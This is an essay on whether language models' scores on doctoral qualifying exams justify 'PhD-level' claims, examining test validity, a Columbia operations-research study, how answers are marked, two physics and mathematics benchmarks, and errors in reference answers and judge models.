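# Does Passing a Doctoral Qualifying Exam Show That a Language Model Has PhD-Level Ability?

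## What a qualifying exam is for and what "PhD-level" can mean

A doctoral student must pass a qualifying exam, usually in the first years of the programme, to go on to dissertation research. Students who fail normally get one more try, and those who fail again leave the programme, sometimes with a master's degree. Over the past few years, researchers have put questions from these exams to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The models now score well above the pass mark. Companies and commentators cite scores like these as proof of "PhD-level" ability, and one 2025 study from Columbia Business School inferred parity with PhD candidates from eight exam questions.

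Whether a model has PhD-level ability and whether an exam result is good evidence of that ability are separate questions, though they are easily confused. A model could be a strong researcher even if its exam score gave almost no reason to think so. Finding a flaw in the evidence therefore does not show that the model is weak.

### The exam and what comes after it

The traditional qualifying exam consists of written papers, an oral examination or both. It lasts a few hours or a few days and covers the first year or two of coursework. The department's own professors write the questions, mark the answers and decide who passes. The exam need not be hard to pass. In *A thesis isn't enough for a PhD*, the computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2026) describes it as a check for a basic understanding of the field and adds that not many students fail.

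Beyond that outline departments differ a great deal, even within one subject. Computer science at two American universities gives an idea of the range.

Stanford Computer Science's *Qualifying Examination* requires students to pass by the end of the third year and allows two attempts. A second failure is by default cause for dismissal. The format depends on the research area and the professor in charge, and may be an in-class written exam, a take-home exam, an oral exam, a written assignment or a mixture. A student in artificial intelligence presents their own research project to three professors for half an hour, then spends another half hour answering questions, which can cover a list of related papers. A student in computer systems works with a panel to choose three or four papers outside the exact topic of the thesis, then has three weeks to read them and write a report of five to ten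 pages. About a week later, the student presents the report to the panel and takes questions. The panel may also ask for a small programming project, such as trying to reproduce a published result in a new setting.

At the University of Illinois, students must attempt the exam by their fourth semester. Under the rules in the Siebel School's *Qualifying Exam*, faculty in the research area appoint three examiners whose work matches the student's interests, generally excluding the student's adviser. The examiners often choose research papers for the student to study. They judge whether the student has "the knowledge, experience, perspective, and determination" to finish a PhD, and whether the student communicates well enough to teach. The student can pass, fail or receive a conditional pass. A conditional pass usually requires taking another course or two.

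Determination is hard to judge from exam answers alone, but the Illinois examiners work in a department that already knows a good deal about each student. Students must finish the core courses and find an adviser before they can take the exam, and they submit a statement of their research interests the semester before. Someone who gives a language model the written questions has only its answers to go on.

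At Stanford, passing the qualifying exam certifies that a student is ready to begin dissertation work in the chosen area. At Illinois, it makes the student eligible to register for thesis hours. The student still has to find a problem, do original research on it, write the dissertation and satisfy a committee that it is good enough. This work commonly takes half or more of a five-year programme. Taken at face value, "the model passed a PhD qualifying exam" therefore compares the model with a second- or third-year student who still has most of the research to do.

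Some of the people who run the exam have a low opinion of it. *Fixing the PhD qualifying exam* (DelSole and Dirmeyer, 2024), a *Physics Today* article by two climate scientists at George Mason University, rejects each of the usual reasons for the traditional format. It argues that a department could make sure students know the core material by requiring mastery of it to pass the courses. Testing whether students can combine ideas from different disciplines measures a valuable skill, but digging into one narrow question is also valuable and is often what wins Nobel Prizes. And examiners looking for creativity will miss it when a student's best ideas lie in a new field that they don't know.

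They have practical complaints too. Under pressure, students forget things they can recall an hour later. Examiners look past the stumbles and guess at a student's potential, and usually only a few professors make that guess. The exam also taught them little as examiners, since they could usually predict the result from a student's coursework. Their main objection is that the exam is contrived, because scientists make their careers by doing research and the exam's tasks have little to do with research.

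DelSole and Dirmeyer base this on their experience overseeing their department's exam for more than twenty years. They give no figures on how students who passed or failed later fared, and it would take such data to show whether exam results predict research ability. They still want to keep some kind of exam, because some students pass all their courses and then struggle to complete a dissertation, and everyone is better off finding that out early.

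Around 2019, their department replaced the exam with a semester-long course in which each student works towards a research paper. The student presents the idea to half the faculty for fifteen minutes, then answers critical questions for another seventy-five. About four weeks later, the student does the same for the other half, who have not discussed the student with their colleagues. At the end, the student hands in a nearly finished manuscript or a proposal containing original research and gives a longer talk, and the whole faculty decides whether the student passes. Those who pass submit the manuscript to a journal and form a dissertation committee. Those who don't can retake the course or turn the work into a master's thesis.

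Perfect answers to coursework questions would count for a lot in a traditional written qualifying exam but very little in some other PhD qualifying exams, so a headline about a model passing one is hard to interpret without knowing which kind it was. The questions people give to models tend to come from written exams, since those are easy to type in and mark.

### Three readings of "PhD-level"

The phrase "PhD-level" became common in AI marketing in the summer of 2025. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-3 had felt to him like talking to a high school student and GPT-4 like talking to a college student, while GPT-5 felt like "an expert in any topic, like a PhD-level expert" (BBC, *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*). OpenAI's written announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), uses "expert-level intelligence" instead.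 A month earlier, Elon Musk had called his own company's chatbot, Grok, "better than PhD level in everything". Carissa Véliz, of the Institute for Ethics in AI, told the BBC that the GPT-5 launch might be mostly marketing.

The doctoral level in Altman's comparison is different from the high school and college levels. High school and college students learn what other people already know, while a doctoral student must also add to that knowledge. Altman was also describing what it felt like to talk to the model, not reporting a test result, and it isn't obvious which test would support his comparison.

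A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), recommends a simple habit for such cases. Before looking at any score, ask what exactly the company is claiming, then what it tested, then whether the two match. The brief's own examples are OpenAI's claim of "human-level performance" on graduate exams for GPT-4 and Anthropic's claim of "graduate-level reasoning capabilities" for its model Claude. With "PhD-level", asking what exactly someone is claiming already does most of the work, because the phrase can carry at least three claims of very different strength:

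- The exam claim: the model would pass this exam.
- The knowledge claim: the model answers set questions across the field as well as doctoral students or graduates do.
- The research claim: the model can do what a PhD certifies, which is original research in the field.

Altman's remark is most naturally a claim about knowledge, and about as broad as such a claim can be, since it covers "any topic". Musk's remark, taken literally, covers everything, including research, though perhaps it shouldn't be taken literally.

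In *What is "PhD-Level Intelligence"?* (2025), on the blog Computational Complexity, the theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow proposed that the phrase should mean the ability to understand a well-presented "research paper or talk in the field", rather than knowledge of facts, which anyone can look up. Many PhD programmes already test this ability with an oral exam on a list of papers the candidate gets in advance. Fortnow gave GPT-5 such an exam on two recent papers about Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network. One paper showed that the algorithm is optimal and the other that it isn't. He thought the model would likely have passed, although its answers were a little more technical than he wanted and a good student might have worked harder to understand the papers intuitively.

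The trial was small, with two papers and one examiner. A reader commented that the newer paper cites the older one, so a model could be expected to handle the apparent contradiction. The definition is still useful. It belongs with the knowledge claim, though Fortnow would probably dislike the word "knowledge", because the candidate is still answering someone else's questions about someone else's work. Fortnow treated research separately. He said a PhD requires significant original research, which he thought models mostly hadn't achieved. His judgement of models dates from September 2025 and is out of date, since AI systems have now proved open theorems, but the distinction between expertise and research doesn't depend on it.

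Claus Wilke, a biologist, objects to the term "PhD-level" itself. In a passage quoted by FlowingData, a site about data and visualisation, he writes that a PhD requires tenacity rather than exceptional intelligence. He readily grants that AI models have tenacity, "as long as somebody pays for the token budget" (tokens are the units of text by which providers bill). His main point is that PhD research happens at the edge of human knowledge, where the researcher deals with facts that few people have encountered or written about. In *3 qualities of successful Ph.D. students*, Might gives a similar account. He watched students succeed and fail at four universities, and attributes success to perseverance, tenacity and cogency.

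If Wilke and Might are right about people, "PhD-level intelligence" refers to a level that the degree never certified, and no exam score could show that a model had reached it. That seems a good reason to drop the word "intelligence" and discuss the research claim, which at least has a definite meaning. Wilke also says that current models cannot really reason, reflect on themselves or keep an accurate picture of a research topic up to date. This is a separate, empirical claim about the models of a particular time. One could test it by giving models research to do, but an exam result would be weak evidence for or against it.

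### From a score to a conclusion

Specialists in educational and psychological testing treat the question of which of the three claims an exam score can support as one of validity, meaning how far evidence and reasoning support a particular conclusion drawn from the score. Most of them now avoid calling a test itself valid or invalid. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Samuel Messick wrote in his 1995 article *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is a property of the meaning of the scores and of the actions people base on them. Scores depend on who is answering and in what setting as well as on the questions, so whether a score keeps its meaning from one group of test-takers to another has to be checked each time.

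The same qualifying exam score can therefore be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. A professor may reasonably conclude from the score that a student is ready to start a dissertation. That doesn't justify concluding the same about a language model, or concluding that either the student or the model can do research.

Messick described two general ways a conclusion drawn from a test can fail. The test may leave out important parts of what it is supposed to measure, or something irrelevant may affect the scores. Irrelevant factors can lower scores, as when a test of subject knowledge contains so much difficult prose that poor readers fail it. They can also raise scores. In Messick's example, some performers taking a test of sight-reading in music already know the piece, so playing it well is weak evidence that they can sight-read. Both problems are concerns when a language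 model takes a qualifying exam, because the exam leaves out most of research and the model may have seen the questions before.

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies this way of thinking to AI. It separates claims about a criterion, which we can measure directly, from claims about a construct, an ability or trait that we can only infer. For example, accuracy on the questions in a certain textbook is a criterion, while mathematical reasoning is a construct. The further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the more evidence it needs.

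Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score could support the claim that a model answers multiple-choice questions of that kind accurately, that it answers specialised scientific questions in general, or that it has a general ability to reason. The narrowest claim depends mainly on whether the questions cover the subject and whether the result holds up in other settings. The claim about general reasoning also requires evidence that the scores agree with other measures of reasoning and that they don't mostly reflect specialised knowledge and memorisation. Salaudeen and colleagues found no evidence of either in the paper that introduced GPQA. They conclude that the test supports narrower claims than people make from it. One of their example claims is that higher GPQA scores predict higher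 scores on a PhD qualifying exam. This is a claim about a criterion, and one could test it by giving models both tests.

By this standard, the exam claim is about a criterion and needs comparatively little evidence. The knowledge claim is about a much wider criterion, all the questions one might set in a field, and it becomes a claim about a construct when someone takes it to mean that the model understands the field as a good student does. For the research claim, one can either treat research ability as a construct and try to infer it from exam answers, or treat research as a criterion and examine the research that the model produces.

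The psychometrician Denny Borsboom and his colleagues hold that validity belongs to the test, not to the conclusions drawn from its scores. Roughly, they consider a test valid if the trait it is meant to measure causes the differences in the scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, see the two views as complementary, one about what measurement is and the other about how to justify what one infers from it. The dispute matters little here, because under either view, anyone who infers an ability from an exam result faces Borsboom's question of whether that ability produces the scores.

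The most practical version of the view that validity belongs to conclusions comes from the testing theorist Michael Kane, who treats validation as a matter of argument. Freiesleben and Zezulka, who adapt his approach to machine learning, write its basic form as

$$M \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

where M is the measurement (here the exam score), A the set of additional assumptions and I the inference someone wants to draw. The score alone does not yield the inference. The work lies in A.

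Kane splits that work into two arguments. In the interpretation or use argument, the researcher states the intended conclusion and every assumption it depends on. The researcher then collects evidence for and against each assumption, which is the validity argument. If some of the assumptions prove doubtful, the researcher must narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports and go through the argument again.

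Freiesleben and Zezulka illustrate cutting back a claim with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used to test image-recognition systems. When other researchers rebuilt the test with new pictures, following the original procedure, the systems did about 11 to 14 per cent worse, but their ranking stayed the same. So ImageNet scores support claims that one system is better than another much more firmly than claims about how accurately a system recognises images in general. Calling a model "PhD-level" is a claim of the less secure kind, because it places the model at an absolute level, and a test that ranks models correctly could still place all of them too high.

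Kane compares the steps of such an argument to the spans of a bridge, because one failed step can break the inference even if the others are sound. The argument from a model's exam answers to the research claim has five steps, and each can fail in a different way.

1. From answers to marks: the marker, whether a professor or a judge model (a language model that marks another model's answers), may give credit to a fluent answer that is wrong or refuse it to a correct one that takes an unexpected route.
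2. From marks on these questions to the wider set of questions: the questions may be too few or too unlike the rest of the field, or the model may have seen them, or close variants of them, in training.
3. From a score to a pass or a comparison with people: the pass mark may not suit the questions the model answered, and the people in the comparison may have been the wrong group or have worked under different conditions.
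4. From a pass or a comparison to an ability: a model may reach the same score as a student in a different way, so that the score is a sign of understanding in the student and of something else in the model.
5. From an ability to research: research may depend on things that the exam never touches, such as choosing a problem worth solving or staying with it for years.

A reader's comment under Fortnow's post on Computational Complexity illustrates the step from a score to an ability. Oral exams work fairly well for people, the reader wrote, because people can't remember lots of material without understanding it. Departments take that assumption for granted with students, but somebody has to check it for a language model.

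The exam claim requires sound marking, enough fresh and representative questions, and a sensible pass mark. The knowledge claim also requires a fair comparison with people and, if it means that the model has the same ability as a student with the same score, a justified inference from score to ability. Supporting the research claim from an exam result requires all five steps of the argument, but someone who has the model's research can judge that instead.

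## The Columbia study: eight exam questions and a claim of parity

The Columbia Business School study moves from exam marks to a claim about PhD candidates in a few paragraphs, so it is easy to see what the claim depends on. In *Performance of LLMs on Stochastic Modeling Operations Research Problems*, Kumar, Peng and colleagues (2025) examined how well language models handle operations research, which uses mathematical models to help organisations make decisions, such as how much stock to order. They presented the work at the 2025 Winter Simulation Conference. All four authors, two professors and two PhD students, belonged to the division that sets the exam.

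### The homework stage

The exam was the second part of the study. The first part used homework, and the third had models write programs for simulation problems, with more mixed results.

The Columbia study began with 175 homework problems from the university's courses. Many asked for proofs of classic results, which models solved very well in a quick test, probably because the solutions are widely available online. Removing these left 71 problems, of which 37 were on probability theory, 23 were on stochastic processes (quantities that change at random over time), and 11 were on stochastic modelling, which applies the other two subjects to practical systems such as warehouses and waiting lines.

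Six models received each problem with the same plain instruction to solve it rigorously and in detail. Because it was impractical to have people mark the more than 400 answers, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o as a judge. It received each answer with the correct solution and gave a mark out of 100. The researchers ran it three times per answer and averaged the marks.

OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, with 96.05, followed by its o1 with 94.65. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 85.80, GPT-4o 79.72, DeepSeek-R1 77.73 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B 74.46. Every model did worst on stochastic modelling, where average scores ranged from 92.58 for o3-mini to 58.18 for Llama. Kumar and colleagues observed that with a pass mark of 60 all six models would easily pass the course. That is true of the overall averages,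 though Llama would have narrowly failed on the stochastic modelling problems alone.

Because of these marks, the researchers already believed that the best models were on a par with PhD students in the field. They used the qualifying exam to test that belief more rigorously.

### Which questions, and which models

For the exam, they kept the two best models, o1 and o3-mini, and added Claude 3.5 Sonnet for comparison. They used only questions on stochastic modelling because that topic had been hardest for the models. After looking through the homework answers, they were convinced that the models could handle any exam question on probability theory or stochastic processes.

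Choosing the weakest topic was a good decision because it made the test harder for the models, but it also means that no model answered a complete exam. Similar programmes examine other subjects too. The first-year exam described in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Operations, Information & Technology Requirements* covers mathematical optimisation as well as probability and stochastic processes.

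The Columbia study uses eight questions selected from past exams in its authors' division. Each starts from a practical situation. One type concerns a virus that spreads from each infected person to a random number of others. Another is the newsvendor problem, in which a seller has to order stock before knowing how many customers will come. Others are about which products a shop should offer, or whether a complicated system of queues will settle down or grow without limit.

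They describe the questions as challenging for junior PhD students but less open-ended than the homework, so that examiners can mark them fairly. In one homework problem in the conference version, jobs rejoin a queue a random number of times, and the student must give and prove conditions under which the queue settles down, which includes deciding what sort of condition to look for. An exam question is more likely to specify the whole system and call for a formula.

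Rice University's *BUSI 573* (2026), a public qualifying exam on stochastic models, has three problems and lasts three hours. Students may use their lecture notes but no electronics. At that pace, the eight Columbia questions would take a student eight hours.

Columbia Business School's *Mathematics Requirement*, a page of programme rules, also requires an oral exam, normally within a year of the written one. The student presents a dissertation proposal, usually to four professors, who judge how well prepared the student is for independent research. The eight questions come from the written exam.

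### A sample question

The division's rules prevent the authors from publishing the eight questions. They instead published a practice question that first-year students receive when preparing for the exam. They say the question is on the easier side.

Requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ per minute and wait in a single line. Each needs a random amount of work W, averaging 1/μ minutes, and the system works on one request at a time. If a request is finished within θ minutes, it leaves. Otherwise the system starts the job over, splitting it into n parts that run in parallel, each taking a random time between 0.5W/n and 1.5W/n. When all the parts are done, combining the results takes a random time D averaging 1/(2μ). The student has to find (a) the condition under which the line doesn't grow forever and (b) the average time a request spends in the system.

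The first thing to notice is that the n parallel parts are a distraction. Since only one request is in service at a time, this is an ordinary single-server queue with an unusual service time S. If M is the time taken by the slowest part, then

$$S = \begin{cases} W & \text{if } W \le \theta \\ \theta + M + D & \text{if } W > \theta \end{cases}$$

Such a queue is stable if work arrives more slowly than the system can do it, that is, if λE[S] < 1, where E[S] is the average service time. So part (a) mainly requires finding E[S].

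The awkward piece is M. The largest of n random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 averages n/(n+1). Rescaling this to the range of the parts gives an average of CW for the slowest part, where C = (3n+1)/(2n(n+1)). The workload W follows an exponential distribution, so the first attempt fails with probability p = e^(−μθ). Averaging over W then gives

$$E[S] = \frac{1-p}{\mu} + p\left[C\left(\theta + \frac{1}{\mu}\right) + \frac{1}{2\mu}\right]$$

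The first term is the average time spent on the first attempt. The second is p times the average time the rest takes after a failed first attempt. For example, if the average workload and the cut-off θ are both one minute and the system splits long jobs into ten parts, E[S] is about 0.92 minutes. The queue stays stable as long as fewer than about 1.09 requests arrive per minute.

Part (b) requires a standard result, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which gives the average time in the system as

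$$E[S] + \frac{\lambda E[S^2]}{2(1-\lambda E[S])}$$

The new ingredient is E[S²], the average of the squared service time. It matters because irregular service times cause longer waits than regular ones with the same average. For a request that fails the first attempt, with workload w, the correct expression is

$$E[S^2 \mid W=w] = \left(\theta + Cw + \frac{1}{2\mu}\right)^2 + \frac{w^2}{n(n+1)^2(n+2)} + \frac{1}{4\mu^2}$$

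The last two terms are the variances of the slowest part and of the combining step. The student still has to average this over all workloads above θ and add the contribution of the requests that finish on the first attempt.

Kumar and colleagues' published solution leaves out both variances, so its answer to part (b) is wrong. In the simplest case, with θ = 0 and n = 1, it gives 3.25/μ² for E[S²] instead of the correct value of about 3.67/μ², which makes the average wait in line about 11 per cent too short. This question wasn't one of the eight, so the error doesn't affect the scores, but nobody outside the division can check the solutions to those eight.

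To answer the question, a student must recognise a familiar kind of queue under an unfamiliar description, know two standard results and do a page of careful calculation. The question supplies every distribution, so the student has little modelling left to do. It is a reasonable test of whether someone has learned the material of a hard course.

### Scores and errors

The authors marked the exam answers by hand. They also had GPT-4o mark them, and for each model its average came within about 1.3 points of theirs. These are the human marks:

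| Question | o1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | 94 | 74 |
| 2 | 96 | 96 | 88 |
| 3 | 91 | 94 | 85 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 88 |
| 5 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 95 | 95 | 85 |
| 7 | 85 | 87 | 80 |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 77 |
| Average | 94.5 | 95.75 | 84.63 |

The lowest mark any model received was Claude's 74 on the first question. The two OpenAI models received identical marks on five of the eight questions, and both did worst on the seventh.

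All three models did better on the exam than on homework problems on the same topic. With GPT-4o judging both, Claude scored 73.48 on the homework and 84.5 on the exam, o1 scored 90.61 and 95.79, and o3-mini scored 92.58 and 96.46. With only 11 homework problems and eight exam questions, the difference could partly be luck, but it fits the authors' remark that exam questions are less open-ended. If that is the reason, the qualifying exam was an easier test of stochastic modelling for these models than the coursework that prepares students for it.

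Kumar and colleagues found that the models had the right intuition and the right overall argument on almost every question, and lost marks mostly for missing calculations or proof steps. GPT-4o's published answer to the practice question has this kind of gap. It derives E[S] correctly and quotes the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, but leaves the calculation of E[S²] unfinished, with the remark that the rest is complicated but follows standard techniques. They conclude that such models could be helpful assistants whose answers might lack rigour.

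### What the claim of parity needs

The study draws two conclusions from these scores. The first is the exam claim, that all three models can pass the qualifying exam "with flying colors". The second is that the models have shown capabilities "at least on par with PhD candidates in the field". This is a strong version of the knowledge claim because it concerns capabilities and a whole field. The abstract goes further by describing the models' proficiency as "on par with human experts in both classroom and practical settings", since people don't usually use "expert" to mean someone who has just passed a qualifying exam.

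The exam claim has a wide margin for error, at least for the stochastic modelling part. If a marker took another 20 points off every answer, o1 and o3-mini would still pass comfortably, and even Claude would narrowly pass with 64.63.

The claim of parity needs much more. The authors introduce it with "in this sense", after pointing out that student scores around or below 60 have consistently occurred over the years. To get from there to parity, all of the following have to be true:

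- The marks are right, which requires correct solutions and markers who gave a model neither more nor less credit than they would give a student.
- Each model would score about the same if it tried again. The study used one answer per model to each question.
- The eight questions are a fair sample of the exam's stochastic modelling questions. The authors chose them "carefully" but don't say by what rule.
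- The models would do as well in the rest of the field. The homework marks support this for probability theory and stochastic processes, but the study has no exam or homework results for other subjects, such as optimisation.
- The models had not met the questions or close variants of them in training. The authors think it unlikely that they had seen the exact questions, since past questions and solutions are private.
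- A pass mark of 60 means the same for eight selected questions as for a real exam.
- The models and the students worked under comparable conditions. Columbia Business School's *State of Doctoral Program* (2022), a review of its PhD programme, recommended that students take exams of this kind on site or against the clock, with little more than a crib sheet.
- Candidates in the field don't typically score higher than the models did. Knowing that some students score near 60 or below doesn't settle this.
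- A given score reflects the same capability in a model as in a student.

Some of these are quite plausible. For instance, I would not expect o3-mini, which scored 95.75, to fail a second attempt. The weakest is probably the one about how candidates typically score, because the study has almost no evidence for it.

### What the authors concede

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset is small, that they can't share the questions and that the exact distribution of past student scores is unknown. They also call for a larger comparison of human and model marking.

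They still consider the test meaningful, mainly because the exam is hard. The core course that prepares students for it has a reputation for being difficult, and students often spend a great deal of time on the course and on revision. The authors also say that they are curious, as teachers and researchers in the field, how models do on these questions, and that the results may inform how they teach and assess students.

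The exam's difficulty makes a high score more impressive, but it doesn't make eight questions more representative or show how well students did on them. The point about teaching is stronger, because a department that sets such questions needs to know whether a chatbot can answer them, whether or not it has the same capability as a student.

### Models of early 2025

The study tested models that were current around the beginning of 2025. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of models due for retirement, dates the versions of o1 and o3-mini to 17 December 2024 and 31 January 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024. The researchers tried to use its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in the homework stage, but kept getting server errors.

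Replacements arrived quickly. By 20 June 2025, GitHub was recommending o3 in place of o1 and o4-mini in place of o3-mini in *Upcoming deprecation of o1, GPT-4.5, o3-mini, and GPT-4o* (2025). OpenAI scheduled the shutdown of o1 and o3-mini for 23 October 2026. o3 is also due to shut down, on 11 December 2026, and OpenAI recommends GPT-6.1 Sol instead. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists 28 October 2025 as the retirement date for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and recommends Claude Sonnet 5.5 as its replacement. The newest models on that list, including Claude Fable 5.2, date from November 2026.

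The division could give its eight questions to a current model, but it would learn little about progress since 2025. Because o3-mini already scored 95.75, a perfect score would improve on that by only 4.25 points.

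## How the answers are marked

In the Columbia study, examiners gave o3-mini 95.75 after reading each answer in full and taking off points for anything wrong or missing. Larger tests of language models are rarely marked this way, because experts need a lot of time to read hundreds of long answers. Researchers mostly check only the final result or have another model mark the answers. Either method can give the same answers a very different score.

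### Three marks for one answer

Suppose an exam question describes a virus outbreak that starts with one person. Each infected person independently infects nobody with probability 1/4 and two others with probability 3/4. The student has to find the probability q that the outbreak eventually dies out, and prove that the answer is correct.

With probability 1/4, the outbreak ends with the first person. Otherwise there are two newly infected people, and the outbreaks that start from them must both die out, which has probability q². So

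$$q = \tfrac14 + \tfrac34 q^2$$

This equation has two solutions, 1/3 and 1. A model might get this far and then pick 1/3 on the grounds that it would be unrealistic for every outbreak to die out.

The result is right, but the reason given for it is bad, because every outbreak would die out if the two probabilities were swapped. A proper proof uses the probability that the outbreak is over within n generations. This probability starts at 0, and putting each value into the right-hand side of the equation gives the next. If one value is at most 1/3, so is the next, so every value is at most 1/3. The values approach q, so q can't be 1.

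An examiner who gives partial credit might award four points out of ten for the equation, two for solving it and four for proving which solution is correct. The model gets six, without the four for the proof. An examiner who compares only final answers gives it all ten, and one who accepts or rejects whole proofs gives it zero.

Comparing final answers is sometimes stricter than having an examiner mark the whole solution. If the model had given the full proof and then carelessly written 2/3 on the last line, the examiner would probably have taken off a point, but the model would have scored zero if only final answers were compared.

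For example, GPT-4o answered part (a) of the Columbia practice question correctly but did not finish part (b). A judge model instructed to mark for correctness and completeness gave the answer 92 out of 100. A marker who checked only the final results would give it one out of two, or zero if a question counts only when every part is right.

Partial credit also depends on how the examiner divides the points. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) used a written marking scheme for each of 145 problems from mathematics competitions. One scheme gives one point for simplifying the problem and two points for each of three later steps. It also caps a proof that stops after the first of those three steps at three points out of seven. A different scheme could give the same unfinished proof one point or four.

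### Final results in physics, whole proofs in mathematics

Two current benchmarks, or standard tests for models, use material from qualifying exams and mark it in very different ways.

*PHYSICS* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,034 problems from physics qualifying exams. The current version, revised in 2026, marks final results only. For this version, the team reviewed 1,297 problems and deleted 752 subquestions because they asked for a proof, an explanation or a drawing. They kept 2,730 that asked for a value, a formula or a short statement. The deletions took out more than a fifth of the subquestions before any model was tested, including every subquestion in 93 problems.

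A judge model compares each result from the tested model with a reference answer. A number has to be within 1 per cent or agree after rounding, and a formula has to be algebraically equivalent. The judge ignores the derivation except when it is necessary for finding the result. A problem counts as solved only if every result is right. On the 602 test problems without figures, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solves 90.4 per cent.

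*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) excludes true-or-false and fill-in-the-blank questions and keeps problems that need a proof or a complete line of reasoning. Its more advanced set has 45 problems from doctoral qualifying exams, graduate textbooks and a student mathematics contest. In one, the model must prove that a certain kind of curve is equivalent to a smooth cubic curve in the plane. The best model, GPT-5.5 at its highest setting, scores 48.9 per cent, the equivalent of 22 of the 45 problems.

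It is tempting to read the gap of more than 40 points as the difference between getting results and proving them. But almost everything else differs too:

| | PHYSICS | AdvancedMathBench, advanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Six areas of physics | Mathematics, mostly graph theory, geometry, topology and algebra |
| Problems behind the score | 602 | 45 |
| What has to be right | Every final result | The whole proof |
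| Marker | A general model with a list of reference answers | A model trained on experts' verdicts |
| Notable removals | 75 defective problems that the leading models had all missed | Problems that models reliably proved |
| Best model | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.5 at its highest setting |
| Score | 90.4% | 48.9% |

The selection of problems probably matters a lot. Kong and colleagues had several leading models attempt each candidate problem and removed those whose proofs a checking model consistently accepted. This is sensible if the aim is to tell strong models apart, but it means the score measures performance only on the harder problems that remained, whereas a real qualifying exam keeps its easy questions. The share of the original problems that models could reliably prove is unknown, but if it were half, a score of 48.9 per cent on the other half would correspond to about 74 per cent overall.

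The choice of model also matters, because no model took both tests. On the 45 advanced problems, GPT-5.2 scored 26.7 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 48.9 per cent, so GPT-6 Astra might well score much higher than GPT-5.5.

Models taking AdvancedMathBench could use well-known theorems, but they were told they would get a zero for citing a result from a paper if school or early undergraduate courses don't teach that result. Doctoral students can normally rely on more advanced results.

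Zhao and colleagues scored the same answers in more than one way, which isolates part of the effect of marking. With partial credit for each correct result in a problem, GPT-6 Astra's score rises from 90.4 to 94.6 per cent. The increase is larger for models in the middle of the ranking. DeepSeek-R1's score rises from 61.5 to 74.1 per cent, and the score of a small model, Ministral-3-14B, rises from 32.4 to 48.2 per cent, above the 40 per cent pass mark that some physics departments use.

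This comparison still covers only final results. Someone would have to mark GPT-6 Astra's derivations to find out how many of its correct results have sound ones, and Zhao and colleagues leave that to future work. Until then, the model's score of 90.4 per cent supports the exam claim only for an exam that asks for results. The score is weaker evidence for an exam with proofs and explanations, and almost no evidence about whether the model would lose marks on the 752 deleted parts.

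### Mistakes in the reference answers

Any marking system depends on someone knowing the right answer. Seven second- and third-year undergraduates prepared the solutions for PHYSICS, and the authors and a second annotator checked them. Zhao and colleagues later had AI agents solve every problem without seeing the reference answer, compare their answers with it, and derive the result again where they differed. This audit corrected a reference answer in 245 of the 1,034 released problems, nearly one in four. In another 264, it corrected only the worked solution.

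Even a small error in the reference answers can matter. One reference answer gave the highest voltage a capacitor can withstand as 9,200 volts instead of 9,100. Under the benchmark's 1 per cent rule, a model that gave the correct answer would have been marked wrong.

After testing the models, Zhao and colleagues rechecked the problems that all five leading models had missed. They removed 75, including 27 with a wrong reference answer and 27 with an ambiguous question or answer. If these problems were spread evenly across the benchmark, keeping them would have lowered GPT-6 Astra's score to about 84 per cent, which would have been misleading because the problems were defective. But this check can only raise the leading models' scores. It would not have caught a wrong reference answer that matched a wrong answer from one of those models.

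GPT-6 Astra was also one of the agents that corrected the answer key. To keep a model from writing its own answers into the key, the rules required an independent derivation and a second verifier for each correction, and the original answer stayed where the dispute was about interpretation. It would still be better if a model under test had no part in deciding the right answers.

Columbia's published practice solution is missing variances, so a marker who trusted it would also take points off a correct answer to part (b). On an exam with eight questions, one bad solution affects an eighth of the total.

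### When a model does the marking

Judge models do different jobs in these studies, some much easier than others. Comparing a result with a reference answer is fairly easy. Zhao and colleagues tested their judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, on 204 made-up responses whose correct verdicts they knew, and it marked 202 correctly. They also had a second judge mark 476 real answers. The two judges disagreed on 31, and human reviewers who didn't know which judge had given which verdict sided with GLM-5.3-Flash on 27.

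Deciding how many points a long argument deserves is harder. GPT-4o did this in the Columbia study, and Kumar and colleagues compared its marks for the exam answers with their own. The 24 pairs of marks had a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that the two sets rose and fell exactly together. The marks in a pair differed by 3.82 points out of 100 on average, and by 11.33 at most. GPT-4o's average mark was only 0.63 points higher. Kumar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is a reliable judge in their setting.

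A correlation would stay the same if a judge added 20 points to every mark. For two fixed markers and a continuous scale, *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) recommends a form of intraclass correlation that counts such a constant difference as disagreement. Calculated from the published marks, the intraclass correlation is 0.77, the same as the ordinary correlation.

The choice of answers limits what the comparison can show. All 48 marks are above 70, so it includes no answer that either marker thought should fail. A judge might tell an 85 from a 95 well and still give 75 to an answer worth 40, and these pairs would not reveal it. Small gaps are also easy to achieve when all the marks are high. A marker who gave every answer 90 without reading it would have been off by only 6.7 points on average.

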